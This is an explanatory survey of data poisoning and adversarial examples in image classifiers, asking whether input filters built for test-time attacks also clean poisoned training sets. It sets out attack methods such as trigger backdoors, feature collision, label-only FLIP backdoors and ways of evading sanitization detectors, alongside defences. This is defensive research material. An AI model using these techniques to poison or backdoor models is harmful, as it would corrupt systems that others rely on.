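# Input filters as a defence against poisoned training data

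## What are input filters, adversarial examples and poisoned training data?

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the trained classifier miscategorises it. In data poisoning, the attacker instead adds or alters some of the training examples before the classifier learns from them. An input filter rejects, transforms or regenerates data before it reaches the model or the training procedure. Engineers built many of these filters to stop adversarial examples, and some designers expect the same filters to protect training too.

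Both attacks are older than current neural networks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces adversarial examples to 2004 work on spam filters, with a forerunner in 1988, and poisoning to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. The way people now collect data makes poisoning easier. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that dataset builders gather material from anonymous, unverified sources on the web, so an outsider can post corrupted files and wait for a crawler to collect them.

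The running example is CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, dogs, birds, frogs, ships and trucks. It has 50,000 photographs for training a model and another 10,000 for testing it. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a computer processes it as a list of 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a company gathers 50,000 such photographs from the web and trains a neural network on them.

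### Adversarial examples

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a trained classifier and a picture that it classified correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer:

$$\min_{r}\ \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, a list of $m$ numbers (3,072 in the running example), and $r$ is the change the attacker adds to it. The function $f$ is the trained classifier, and $l$ is the wrong label, say "truck" for a picture of a cat. The length $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The last condition keeps every value in the changed picture between 0 and 1, so it is still a valid picture. The attacker searches for a change to one picture and leaves $f$ as it is.

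The exact answer is too hard to compute for neural networks, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it and found a close adversarial example for every sample in every network they studied. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the figures hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, but adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that spread reduced accuracy to zero.

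Later work mostly turns the problem around. It fixes how large the change may be and asks for the most damaging one. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

where $\delta$ is the change, $\mathcal S$ is the set of changes allowed, $y$ is the correct label and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets and that the attacker here leaves alone. $L$ is the loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The usual method, projected gradient descent, computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the picture back into $\mathcal S$ if it has strayed outside, and repeats.

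Mądry and colleagues used the same formula to build a defence called adversarial training. The developer chooses $\theta$ to minimise the average of these worst-case losses, which in practice means continually attacking the training pictures and training the model on the results. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against a strong attacker who knew its parameters. Adversarial training is not an input filter, because it changes how the model learns, but researchers often test it alongside filters.

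### How large a change may be

The set $\mathcal S$ expresses a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make to one input. Researchers measure the change with a norm, and their choice of norm determines which changes fit the budget. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the overall length defined above. The $\ell_0$ norm counts how many values change.

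A common $\ell_\infty$ budget for small photographs is 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Changing all 3,072 values in such a photograph by this maximum gives a faint change across the whole picture, with an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74. Turning one black pixel white gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.73, but changes that pixel by about 32 times the $\ell_\infty$ budget. Two attacks with equal $\ell_2$ budgets can therefore look very different, and a filter that blurs away one may leave the other in place.

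Budgets are an imperfect proxy for what a human would notice. Mądry and colleagues call broader notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research. Poisoning also needs a limit on the share of the training set that the attacker controls. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, give 1% as a typical figure for the attacks they study, which here means 500 photographs.

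### Poisoning as a problem inside a problem

A poisoner never touches the model directly. The attacker picks data, somebody else trains on the data, and only then does any harm appear. To pick well, the attacker has to predict what training will do, and that puts one optimisation inside another. Goldblum and colleagues write the case of a single target picture as

$$\min_{X_p\in\mathcal C}\ L\big(F(x^t,\theta'),\,y^{adv}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta'=\arg\min_{\theta}\ L\big(F(X_p\cup X_c,\theta),\,Y\big)$$

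The condition on the right describes the company's training run. $X_p$ is the set of poisoned photographs, $X_c$ the set of clean ones, and $Y$ their labels. $F$ is the network, and $\theta'$ is the parameter setting that gives the lowest loss on poisoned and clean photographs together. The left-hand part describes the attacker's aim. From the set $\mathcal C$ of permissible poisons (for example, those within 8/255 of a real photograph), the attacker wants those that lead the trained network to give the unaltered target picture $x^t$ the label $y^{adv}$.

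The left-hand side changes with the attacker's aim. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, show that to ruin the model's performance overall, an attacker maximises the loss on clean photographs. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input carries a particular pattern, called a trigger. To create one, the attacker minimises the loss on photographs that carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and adds a second term that keeps accuracy on clean photographs high to avoid suspicion.

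Like poisoning, adversarial training nests one optimisation inside another, but the developer anticipates the attacker's response rather than the other way round. The poisoner's problem takes a great deal of computation to solve. Following the gradient exactly requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, and Cinà and colleagues note that the time for this grows with the cube of the number of parameters and the memory with the square. For a network with a million parameters, the matrix has a trillion entries. Attackers therefore use shortcuts, and the weaknesses of those shortcuts matter when judging filters that appear to work.

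Feature collision is one of them. Inside a trained network, the layers before the last turn each picture into a list of features, and the last layer classifies by those. For a chosen target $x_t$ and an ordinary photograph $x_b$ from the class the attacker wants, the attacker solves

$$x_p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x)-f(x_t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|_2^2$$

In this formula, $f$ gives a picture's features rather than its label. The first term moves the poison $x_p$ towards the target in feature space, the second keeps it looking like $x_b$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. If a dog photograph has the features of one particular bird and the label "dog", the last layer learns to label that region of feature space "dog", including the bird. Feature collision works in fine-tuning (or transfer learning), where the company takes a finished network and retrains only its last part. When the company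 trains from scratch, the features shift during training, and Cinà and colleagues report that feature collision then fails completely. Gradient matching, used in the Witches' Brew attack, works better against training from scratch. The attacker alters the poisons so that each training step taken to fit them also moves the network towards the wrong answer on the target.

### Four kinds of poison

**Mislabelled examples with a trigger.** The attacker pastes a small yellow square into the corner of 500 assorted photographs and labels them all "truck". A model trained on them then classifies any photograph with the square as a truck. Gu and colleagues introduced this attack in 2017 under the name BadNets. The literature usually calls it *dirty-label*, as in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). Besides patches, Cinà and colleagues describe functional triggers,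 which blend a pattern into the picture or warp it slightly, and semantic triggers, such as a pair of sunglasses on a face. A patch is usually not constrained by an $\ell_\infty$ budget, since it replaces a few pixels outright. The attack's weakness is that a person who looks through the images labelled "truck" will see that some show other things, such as frogs.

In a **clean-label targeted poisoning** attack, the attacker makes invisible changes to some correctly labelled dog photographs so that the trained model classifies one particular photograph of a bird as a dog. Checking the labels by hand does not expose the attack, because they are correct. In many experiments, researchers craft the poisons for one image file and then test on the same file. Cinà and colleagues object that such an attack may fail on a second photograph of the same bird in different light. The published success rates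 therefore apply to an attacker who knows the test picture in advance.

In a **clean-label backdoor** attack, the poisoned training examples keep their correct labels. For example, the attacker lays a faint wave pattern over photographs of trucks labelled "truck", and later lays the same pattern over a ship to have it classified as a truck. In a variant called Hidden Trigger, the trigger is a patch that appears only at test time. The attacker uses feature collision to give ordinary-looking training photographs the features of patched ones. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors that use wrong labels, but *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* cites a 2023 attack that had a high success rate with a very small share of the training data poisoned.

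**Availability poisons** make a trained model do badly on ordinary photographs in general. For example, someone might add a faint perturbation to all 50,000 photographs in a training set. Older versions flip labels instead. Cinà and colleagues doubt that the version with faint perturbations is realistic, since it assumes an attacker who controls almost the whole training set. But the attacker may be the owner of the photographs. Goldblum and colleagues describe social media companies that could perturb users' pictures before publishing them, so that competitors who scrape them get nothing of use. This is why researchers also call such data unlearnable. In that setting the "attacker" is protecting property and the "defender" with a filter is the scraper, so a successful defence reported in a paper may also help scrapers use pictures that someone tried to protect.

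The kinds differ in what the attacker must be able to change, and this decides where a filter has anything to work on.

| Attack | Changes training photographs | Changes training labels | Changes the photograph at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | No | No | Yes |
| Mislabelled examples with a trigger | Yes, some | Yes | Yes, adds the trigger |
| Clean-label targeted poison | Yes, a few | No | No |
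| Clean-label backdoor | Yes, some | No | Yes, adds the trigger |
| Availability poison (unlearnable data) | Yes, often all | No | No |

Backdoors and adversarial examples are easy to confuse because in both, the attacker submits an altered picture to a finished model. According to Cinà and colleagues, they differ in when the attacker chooses the alteration. The attacker finds an adversarial perturbation by searching for a change that fools the finished model, but chooses a backdoor trigger before training starts. The trigger works only because the model has learned to respond to it.

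### Three kinds of filter

A detector labels each input clean or malicious and discards those it labels malicious. Usually it computes a score, such as how far a picture's features lie from those of its class, and applies a threshold. The case for using detectors on training data is that a poisoned example must differ from ordinary ones in some way to affect training, which is the rationale Cinà and colleagues give for cleaning training sets. The argument is sound, but a defender still has to work out which difference to measure, and a score devised for adversarial examples may measure the wrong one.

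Fixed transformations apply the same operation, such as JPEG compression, blurring, resizing or reducing the number of colours, to every picture without deciding whether it is suspect. They are intended to destroy a faint, carefully tuned perturbation while leaving the subject of the picture recognisable. Clean pictures also lose detail.

A purifier uses a generative model, one that has learned to produce realistic pictures, to replace each input with a cleaned version. Most current purifiers rely on diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures step by step. Hong and colleagues first add noise to each training photograph,

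$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\mathcal N(0,I)$$

and then let the diffusion model remove it. Here $\mathcal N(0,I)$ is random noise drawn independently for every value, $t$ is the step of the diffusion process (a number this time, and not the mark of a target) and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original remains. The defender chooses a noise level $\sigma$ and finds the step at which $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t=\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=0.25$, for instance, the noisy picture is about 0.97 times the original plus 0.24 times pure noise. The noise drowns the small perturbation, and the diffusion model then fills in plausible detail from what it knows of photographs in general.

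Attackers can use the same tools to strip watermarks, the hidden ownership marks in images. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists compression, denoising and regeneration by diffusion models as ways to do this. A watermark and a clean-label poison are both faint signals meant to survive copying.

Apart from input filters, many defences against poisoning alter the training procedure, search a finished model for signs of a backdoor, or try to repair the model. These other defences appear in later experiments mainly as comparisons.

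### Where a filter can stand

A filter placed before training processes the 50,000 photographs, and the company trains on the output. Hong and colleagues put their purifier here. Only a filter in this position can keep poison out of training, and in principle it works against all four kinds. It doesn't protect against adversarial examples, because they arrive after training.

Most filters for adversarial examples were built to run before prediction, checking or altering each new photograph before it reaches the trained model. A filter in this position can still stop a backdoor from being activated if it catches or destroys the trigger, although the backdoor remains in the model. It can't help against availability poisons, because training has already made the model bad at clean photographs. Its effect on targeted poisons is less clear. The target photograph contains nothing malicious for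 a detector to find, but a transformation does alter the photograph slightly, and if these attacks are as brittle as Cinà and colleagues suspect, that might sometimes be enough to make them fail.

The company can also filter both the training data and the incoming inputs. A developer who compresses the training photographs may want to compress incoming ones too, since a model does best on pictures that resemble those it was trained on. BagFlip, a defence that NIST describes, adds noise to both training and test examples. When filtering both stops a backdoor, the result doesn't show which filter was responsible. The first may have kept the model from learning the trigger, or the model may have learned it and the second filter may have damaged the trigger in the incoming inputs.

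### How experiments keep score

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the poisoned model gives the attacker's chosen output. For a backdoor, an attempt is one test photograph with the trigger, so a single poisoned model can be used for thousands of attempts. For a targeted poison, an attempt is the whole cycle of choosing a target, crafting the poisons, training a network and checking one prediction. A rate based on 100 attempts then requires 100 trained networks. Small differences between filters in such experiments are weak evidence that one filter is better, because 4 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

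Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test photographs that the model classifies correctly. It should be reported alongside attack success, because a filter that turned every photograph grey would stop most poisons but also prevent most learning. When Hong and colleagues purified training data against Bullseye Polytope, a clean-label targeted attack on fine-tuning, noise at $\sigma=1.0$ cut attack success from 100% to 1% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 79.2%, while $\sigma=0.25$ stopped every attack and left clean accuracy at 92.6%. For availability poisons, clean accuracy also measures the attack itself, and a filter succeeds to the extent that it restores accuracy to the level of a model trained on clean data.

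A detector's true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input raises both. Suppose a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% screens 50,000 training photographs, of which 500 are poisoned. It would remove 450 poisoned photographs and 2,475 clean ones, so about five in six of the discarded photographs would be harmless. Fifty poisoned photographs would remain, roughly 0.1% of what is left. Whether the filter stops the attack depends on how many poisoned photographs the attack needs, so a detection rate alone does not show that a model is safe.

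All these figures also depend on what the attacker knew. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data and the model's design and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about them and often crafts the poisons on a substitute model, hoping they will also work on the target. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, including the filter and its settings. A low attack success rate is much stronger evidence that a filter works if the attack was adaptive than if the attacker didn't know about the filter. The strongest evidence is a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction. Researchers obtain some certificates by randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the data.

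## Why might a filter built for test-time attacks also clean training data?

A clean-label poison and an adversarial example can be much the same: a photograph plus a faint change that an attacker computed using a neural network. Researchers often set the same limit on the size of the change for both, and compute both by projected gradient descent. *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) described its faint training noise as a training-time analogue of adversarial examples. If a filter removes such changes from photographs given to a finished model, it ought to remove them from training photographs as well.

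A perfect filter $T$ would satisfy $T(x+\delta)=T(x)$ for every input $x$ and every change $\delta$ within the attacker's budget. If the labels are correct, the poisoned and clean training sets are then identical after filtering, so the poison can't affect training. Real filters, such as compression or blurring, only approximate this and may weaken a perturbation without removing all of it.

Whatever remains of a perturbation after filtering probably matters more in training than at prediction. A weakened perturbation may no longer be strong enough to change the answer of a finished model, which responds to inputs in a fixed way. But a network in training adjusts to its data, so if a weakened pattern still accompanies the label "cat" in thousands of photographs, the network can learn to rely on it. A filter with a good record against adversarial examples therefore needs a separate test on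 training data, especially against availability poisons, where the attacker may have altered every photograph. The defender does have an advantage in timing, because the poisoner usually has to release the data before the defender picks a filter.

### Adversarial examples as training data

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, took ordinary adversarial examples, kept the correct labels and trained new networks on them. They wanted an availability poison, and they avoided the costly nested optimisation by dropping the training problem inside it. They trained one network on clean photographs, froze its parameters at $\theta^*$, and solved

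$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ \sum_i L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a training photograph, $y_i$ its label and $\delta_i$ the change to it. This is the test-time attack of Mądry and colleagues, run for 250 steps on each training photograph. In a class-targeted version, Fowl and colleagues moved all the photographs of a class towards one particular wrong class. On CIFAR-10 they moved cats towards "frog" and frogs towards "truck", again without touching the labels.

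A ResNet-18, a common image classifier, reached 94.56% accuracy on clean test photographs after training on clean data. Training on the poisons at 8/255 lowered this to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing, and training on them at 4/255 lowered it to 40.14%. Four other network designs reached between 6% and 11% at 8/255, although the attacker had used only a ResNet-18 to make the poisons. Methods designed specifically for poisoning did less damage, and the most effective of them left accuracy at 19.85%. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the class-targeted version lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%.

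The size of the change doesn't explain the damage, because training on photographs with random noise still gave 90.52% accuracy. The poisoned network classified 99.99% of the poisoned training photographs correctly, but only 6.16% of the unaltered originals. For most photographs, then, it labels the poisoned version $x+\delta$ correctly and the original $x$ incorrectly. Moving from $x+\delta$ to $x$ is a change of $-\delta$, which is within the same budget, so the clean photograph is an adversarial example for the poisoned network that no one had to search for.

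Fowl and colleagues attribute this to what the perturbations contain. A cat photograph moved towards "frog" contains faint patterns that networks use to recognise frogs. Because the photograph is still labelled "cat", a network trained on it learns to connect those patterns with cats, and then classifies clean frogs as cats. Two checks support this explanation. The poisoned networks confused the same pairs of classes that the attack had linked. And when the researchers relabelled each poisoned photograph with the class that the original network assigned to it, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. In a further experiment, a network trained without any cat photographs learned to recognise clean cats from pictures of other things that the attack had moved towards "cat". Relabelling is not a useful repair, however, because it requires the attacker's network or clean data from which to train a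 similar one.

All this suggests that a filter built for test-time attacks should also work on poisoned training data, because the poisons do their harm through the same faint features that those attacks exploit. When Fowl and colleagues made their poisons with an adversarially trained network, which relies less on such features, a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data still reached 81.79% accuracy.

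Their test of defences was less encouraging. Each defence ran during training, on class-targeted poisons at 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean test photographs |
|---|---|
| Clean training data, no defence | 94.56% |
| Poisoned data, no defence | 7.25% |
| Adversarial training | 83.01% |
| DP-SGD (clips training gradients and adds noise to them) | 24.61% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of photographs and their labels) | 15.86% |
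| Gaussian smoothing (blurring) | 11.94% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one photograph into another) | 10.09% |
| Cutout (removes part of each photograph) | 8.11% |
| Random noise | 6.55% |

Blurring and random noise are the closest to the input filters that people use against adversarial examples, and neither helped much. Only adversarial training helped substantially, and its accuracy was still more than 11 points below that of clean training. It also takes a lot of computation, and on large datasets it can reduce accuracy far more. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for a larger network on clean ImageNet data.

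Later compression results against availability poisons were much better than those from 2021. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports that two newer defences, ISS and AVA, achieve recovery rates above 80% on every unlearnable dataset it tested. The 2021 table shows that some simple transformations fail at the settings Fowl and colleagues chose, but not that all simple transformations fail.

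### Why adversarial training helps

Fowl and colleagues' result fits a theorem from Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. Let $\mathcal D$ be the distribution of clean photographs and labels, and $\widehat{\mathcal D}$ the distribution after the attacker has moved each photograph by at most $\epsilon$. The natural risk $\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal D)$ is the average loss of a classifier $f$ on clean photographs. The adversarial risk $\mathcal R_{\text{adv}}(f,\widehat{\mathcal D})$ is the average, over poisoned photographs, of the worst loss that $f$ has anywhere within $\epsilon$ of each one. Then

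$$\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal D)\ \le\ \max_{\mathcal D'\in\mathcal B(\widehat{\mathcal D},\epsilon)}\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal D')\ =\ \mathcal R_{\text{adv}}(f,\widehat{\mathcal D})$$

Here $\mathcal B(\widehat{\mathcal D},\epsilon)$, an $\infty$-Wasserstein ball, contains every distribution that someone could produce from the poisoned one by moving each photograph at most $\epsilon$ and leaving its label alone. If the attacker moved every photograph by at most $\epsilon$, then moving each one back restores the clean data. The clean distribution is therefore in the ball, and its loss can't exceed the maximum loss over the ball. Adversarial training on the poisoned photographs reduces that maximum, which lowers the upper limit on the clean loss.

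The bound depends on several assumptions. The labels must be correct, and a change of size $\epsilon$ must not alter what a photograph shows. The defender's budget must be at least as large as the attacker's, or there is no guarantee, but increasing it further loosens the bound. The theorem concerns whole distributions, so a developer with 50,000 photographs must assume that low adversarial risk on those carries over to new ones. Projected gradient descent also only approximates the worst case. Even if all of this holds, the bound is of little use when adversarial risk remains high after adversarial training.

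Tao and colleagues use a simplified model to show where the damage comes from. Each input has one strong feature, which averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, and $d$ weak features, which average $+\eta$ and $-\eta$. An attacker who can change each value by $2\eta$ can reverse all the weak features in the training data without changing the strong one. The best classifier for those data treats each weak feature as evidence for the wrong class. On a clean input, its average score in favour of the correct class is $1-d\eta^2$. With $\eta=0.01$ and 10,000 weak features, that is $1-10{,}000\times0.0001=0$, so the classifier can only guess. With more weak features, it does worse than guessing, much as the poisoned networks did. In this model, adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak features, because an attacker limited to changes of $2\eta$ can reverse them.

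The experiments on CIFAR-10 covered six availability attacks at 8/255. Standard training of a ResNet-18 gave clean accuracies between 9.40% and 61.35%, and adversarial training raised them to between 82.84% and 86.74%. Adding random noise during training made little difference to most of the attacks. When the training data was clean, however, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 94.62% to 85.18%. Filters are appealing largely because one that removed the poison and kept more of the image would be a better choice.

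One of the six attacks undermines part of the transfer argument. It adds the same random pattern to every photograph in a class, with a different pattern for each class. The attack requires no optimisation, and generating the patterns took 0.1 minutes, yet accuracy under standard training fell to 10.12%. The network apparently learns the pattern because it is an easy clue to the label. A filter that works by disrupting carefully optimised perturbations may therefore have no effect on this attack. Adversarial training worked well against it, and in a separate experiment even a small defence budget was enough.

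Later work has found limits to the defence. Tao, Feng and colleagues showed in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) that poisoned data can leave an adversarially trained model accurate on clean photographs but vulnerable to adversarial examples. They proved that a defence budget of $2\epsilon$ always prevents this, and suggested $1.5\epsilon$ to $1.75\epsilon$ in practice. Other researchers have designed availability poisons to resist adversarial training. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, two of these, REM and SEM, work only when the defender's budget is less than half the attacker's. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes a poison that limited adversarial training to 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% lower than training on the original data.

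The theorem also does not cover targeted poisons and backdoors, because it bounds an average over clean photographs. A targeted poison spoils one prediction, which hardly changes an average over 10,000 test photographs, and a backdoor has no effect until a trigger appears. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) adapted adversarial training to these attacks by creating poisons during training and inserting them into the training batches. They report that this method withstands adaptive attacks and reduces performance less than ordinary adversarial training does.

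### False labels and large triggers

The transfer argument depends on the harm coming from a small change to the picture. But when poisoned examples have both a trigger and a wrong label, much of the harm comes from the label. Even if a purifier perfectly restored a photograph of a frog mislabelled as a truck, the wrong label would remain. Filters for adversarial examples aren't designed to check labels, because the new photographs given to a finished model don't have any.

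*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduces FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only the labels of the training photographs. FLIP trains networks on a conventionally backdoored dataset and records how their parameters change. It then searches for labels that make the parameters change in a similar way when training on the clean photographs, and converts the result into ordinary class labels. Changing 2% of the CIFAR-10 labels gave an attack success rate of 99.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8%. An image filter applied before training has nothing to remove, though it could still act on the trigger at test time.

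The argument that a test-time filter also works on training data is weaker when the trigger is large, for both mislabelled and clean-label backdoors. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) measured a corner patch that changes 9 pixels by up to 199/255, about 25 times the usual budget. There is no particular reason to expect a defence designed for faint changes to affect such a patch.

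Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested adversarial training against a small checkerboard patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 12/255 left attack success at 100%, even though clean accuracy fell to about 80%. At 16/255 the backdoor nearly disappeared, but clean accuracy fell to about 70%. A version that moves pixels instead of changing their values cut attack success to 3.03% with 84.21% clean accuracy, probably because it distorts the patch. Moving pixels worked poorly against a trigger blended faintly over the whole picture, but an $\ell_\infty$ budget of only 4/255 reduced that trigger's attack success from 98.47% to 4.56%.

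Below 12/255, larger budgets made the patch attack more successful. This agrees with a broader pattern that *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports from several studies: models made robust to certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. So a defence that works well at test time can make one kind of poisoning more effective.

Some clean-label backdoors combine a large trigger patch with a small perturbation. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry found that a trigger on correctly labelled photographs achieved little by itself, because the network could classify the photographs by their ordinary content. They made the photographs harder to classify, in one version by adding adversarial perturbations, so that the network had to rely on the trigger. A filter that removes the perturbation might weaken such an attack even if the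 patch survives. But Gao and colleagues reached 100% attack success with correctly labelled photographs and a patch alone, so the perturbation isn't always necessary.

### Poisons that look harmless one at a time

A detector of adversarial examples checks each input separately, usually for signs that a small change has pushed it towards the wrong class. Poisons need not show such signs. One of Tao and colleagues' availability attacks makes each photograph easier for an ordinary network to classify correctly. When every photograph in a class was given the same pattern, these changes reduced the accuracy of a newly trained network to 13.58%. Each photograph looks like an unusually good example of its class, and the damage comes from repeating the pattern. Clean-label targeted poisons made by gradient matching can also work through their combined effect on the training steps.

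*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed the same problem for availability poisons made of a few added examples. One detector discards any example that lies far from its five nearest neighbours. The attacker gets past it by placing several poisons close together, so that each has near neighbours. With 3% poisoned data, the paper's attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, despite the detectors. Both were simple linear classifiers, and the attacker knew the test data and the training procedure. Older attacks, designed without detectors in mind, failed against the same defences, so detectors can be useful against an attacker who doesn't plan for them.

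### No trusted model before training

Many test-time detectors use the features or confidence of a finished model. Before training, the defender has no such model, and one trained on the suspect data will already have fitted the poison. This problem applies to every kind of poison, though it has been measured most clearly for label-only backdoors.

Dey and Islam ran one detector on several sets of features. It scores each photograph by the share of its nearest neighbours that have a different label. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The backdoor made the model classify dogs with a trigger as cats. The detector scored 0.546 on features from a network trained on the poisoned labels and 0.995 on features from the same type of network trained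 on correct labels, but a defender who had the correct labels wouldn't need the detector. It scored 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without any of the labels.

A purifier needs a generative model, and the defender has to trust the pictures that model was trained on. Fixed transformations such as compression avoid this problem because they need no trained model. The DINOv2 result suggests that using a public model could also solve it, provided that the model is trustworthy and suits the data.

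Defenders can also collect a small set of verified clean examples and compare everything else with it. According to *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), a set smaller than 1% of the training data can be enough, but it has to be very pure. *SAGE* (2026) cites a test of five such defences in which performance collapsed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. For CIFAR-10, fewer than five poisoned photographs in a verified set of 500 could then make the defence fail.

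### The cost of discarding data

A detector that wrongly rejects a photograph at test time leaves one user without a prediction, but wrongly rejecting training photographs leaves the model with less to learn from and may lower its accuracy for everyone. *SAGE* notes that filters tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poisons. This loss occurs with any kind of poison, and even when there is none.

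Discarding some clean training data may lower accuracy only slightly. Fowl and colleagues trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and got 94.56% accuracy from all of them, 93.90% from 80%, 92.48% from half and 82.30% from a tenth. A real detector may lower accuracy more, since it would tend to remove unusual photographs, which can be the only examples of their kind.

The choice of detector matters too. Dey and Islam tested two detectors against a label-only backdoor that made a model classify trucks as deer. SPECTRE, an established detector, cut attack success to 0.97% by deleting 20% of every class. A detector based on the public features deleted 6% of the data and gave higher clean accuracy and lower attack success. But on three harder pairs of classes, the second detector left about a quarter of the attack in place.

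Discarding poisoned data may not work against availability poisons. Tao and colleagues point out that if the attacker has perturbed every photograph, a detector that catches them all leaves nothing to train on. The defender then has to train on the poisoned photographs, either by changing how the model learns or by first repairing the photographs with a filter.

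## Do detectors of adversarial examples recognise poisoned data?

Dasgupta and Gupta (2022), in *Dual-filtering (DF) schemes for learning systems to prevent adversarial attacks*, describe a system that checks every input before it reaches a classifier and then checks the classifier's answer. They built it to stop adversarial examples. They also write that it can run during training and that its input filters may detect and deter poisoning, but their experiments don't test this. Their description is detailed enough to work out roughly what the system would do with a poisoned training set, and other researchers have since tried similar detectors on backdoors.

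### How dual filtering works

The input filter has a library of common image-processing operations, such as blurring, sharpening, edge detection, added noise and Fourier transforms. It applies an operation to a copy of the image, takes the difference between the copy and the original, and computes a few statistics of that difference, including the mean and spread of its brightness histogram and its signal-to-noise ratio along rows and columns. Blurring a clean photograph removes some edges and texture. Blurring an adversarial example also removes some of the attacker's noise, so the difference should have unusual statistics.

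The classifier never receives the blurred copy, so dual filtering is a detector even though it blurs images. An image it accepts reaches the classifier with any perturbation still in it.

To decide what counts as unusual, the defender runs each filter over a set of clean images and records the mean $\bar\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$, minimum and maximum of each statistic. The accepted range runs from $L$ to $U$:

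$$L=\text{Min}-\frac{\sigma}{\bar\mu},\qquad U=\text{Max}+\frac{\sigma}{\bar\mu}$$

If a statistic has a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 2, a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 16, the range is 4.8 to 16.2. Every image in the reference set falls inside the range it helped to define, at least when the mean is positive. This is harmless at test time, when the defender can use old images to judge new ones. But a company that computed the ranges from its suspect training photographs would reject none of them, however many were poisoned. It would need a separate set of images that it already trusts.

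Single filters did poorly. Dasgupta and Gupta tested about 30 of them on adversarial images made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using 250 images for each of four attacks. Each filter detected between 50% and 75% of the images. Dasgupta and Gupta give no false positive rates for this test, and a detector that flagged half of all images at random would catch about half of the adversarial ones.

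The system applies several filters in sequence, and the designers search for good sequences. With 17 filters and at least six in each sequence, there are about 967 trillion possibilities, counting different orders separately because order affects the running time. The designers use a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sequences, scores them, keeps the best, and recombines and mutates those to produce new ones. Sequences score higher for accuracy, speed and variety, where variety is the share of filter families (edge filters, texture filters and so on) that the sequence draws on. The search produces a collection of good sequences, and the system picks one at random for each input so that an attacker can't predict which one to evade.

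Calculating the accuracy part of the score requires both clean and malicious images. A search scored on adversarial noise will find filters that respond to adversarial noise. To tune the same search for poisons, the defender would need samples of the poison, and a company that has just scraped 50,000 photographs doesn't have them.

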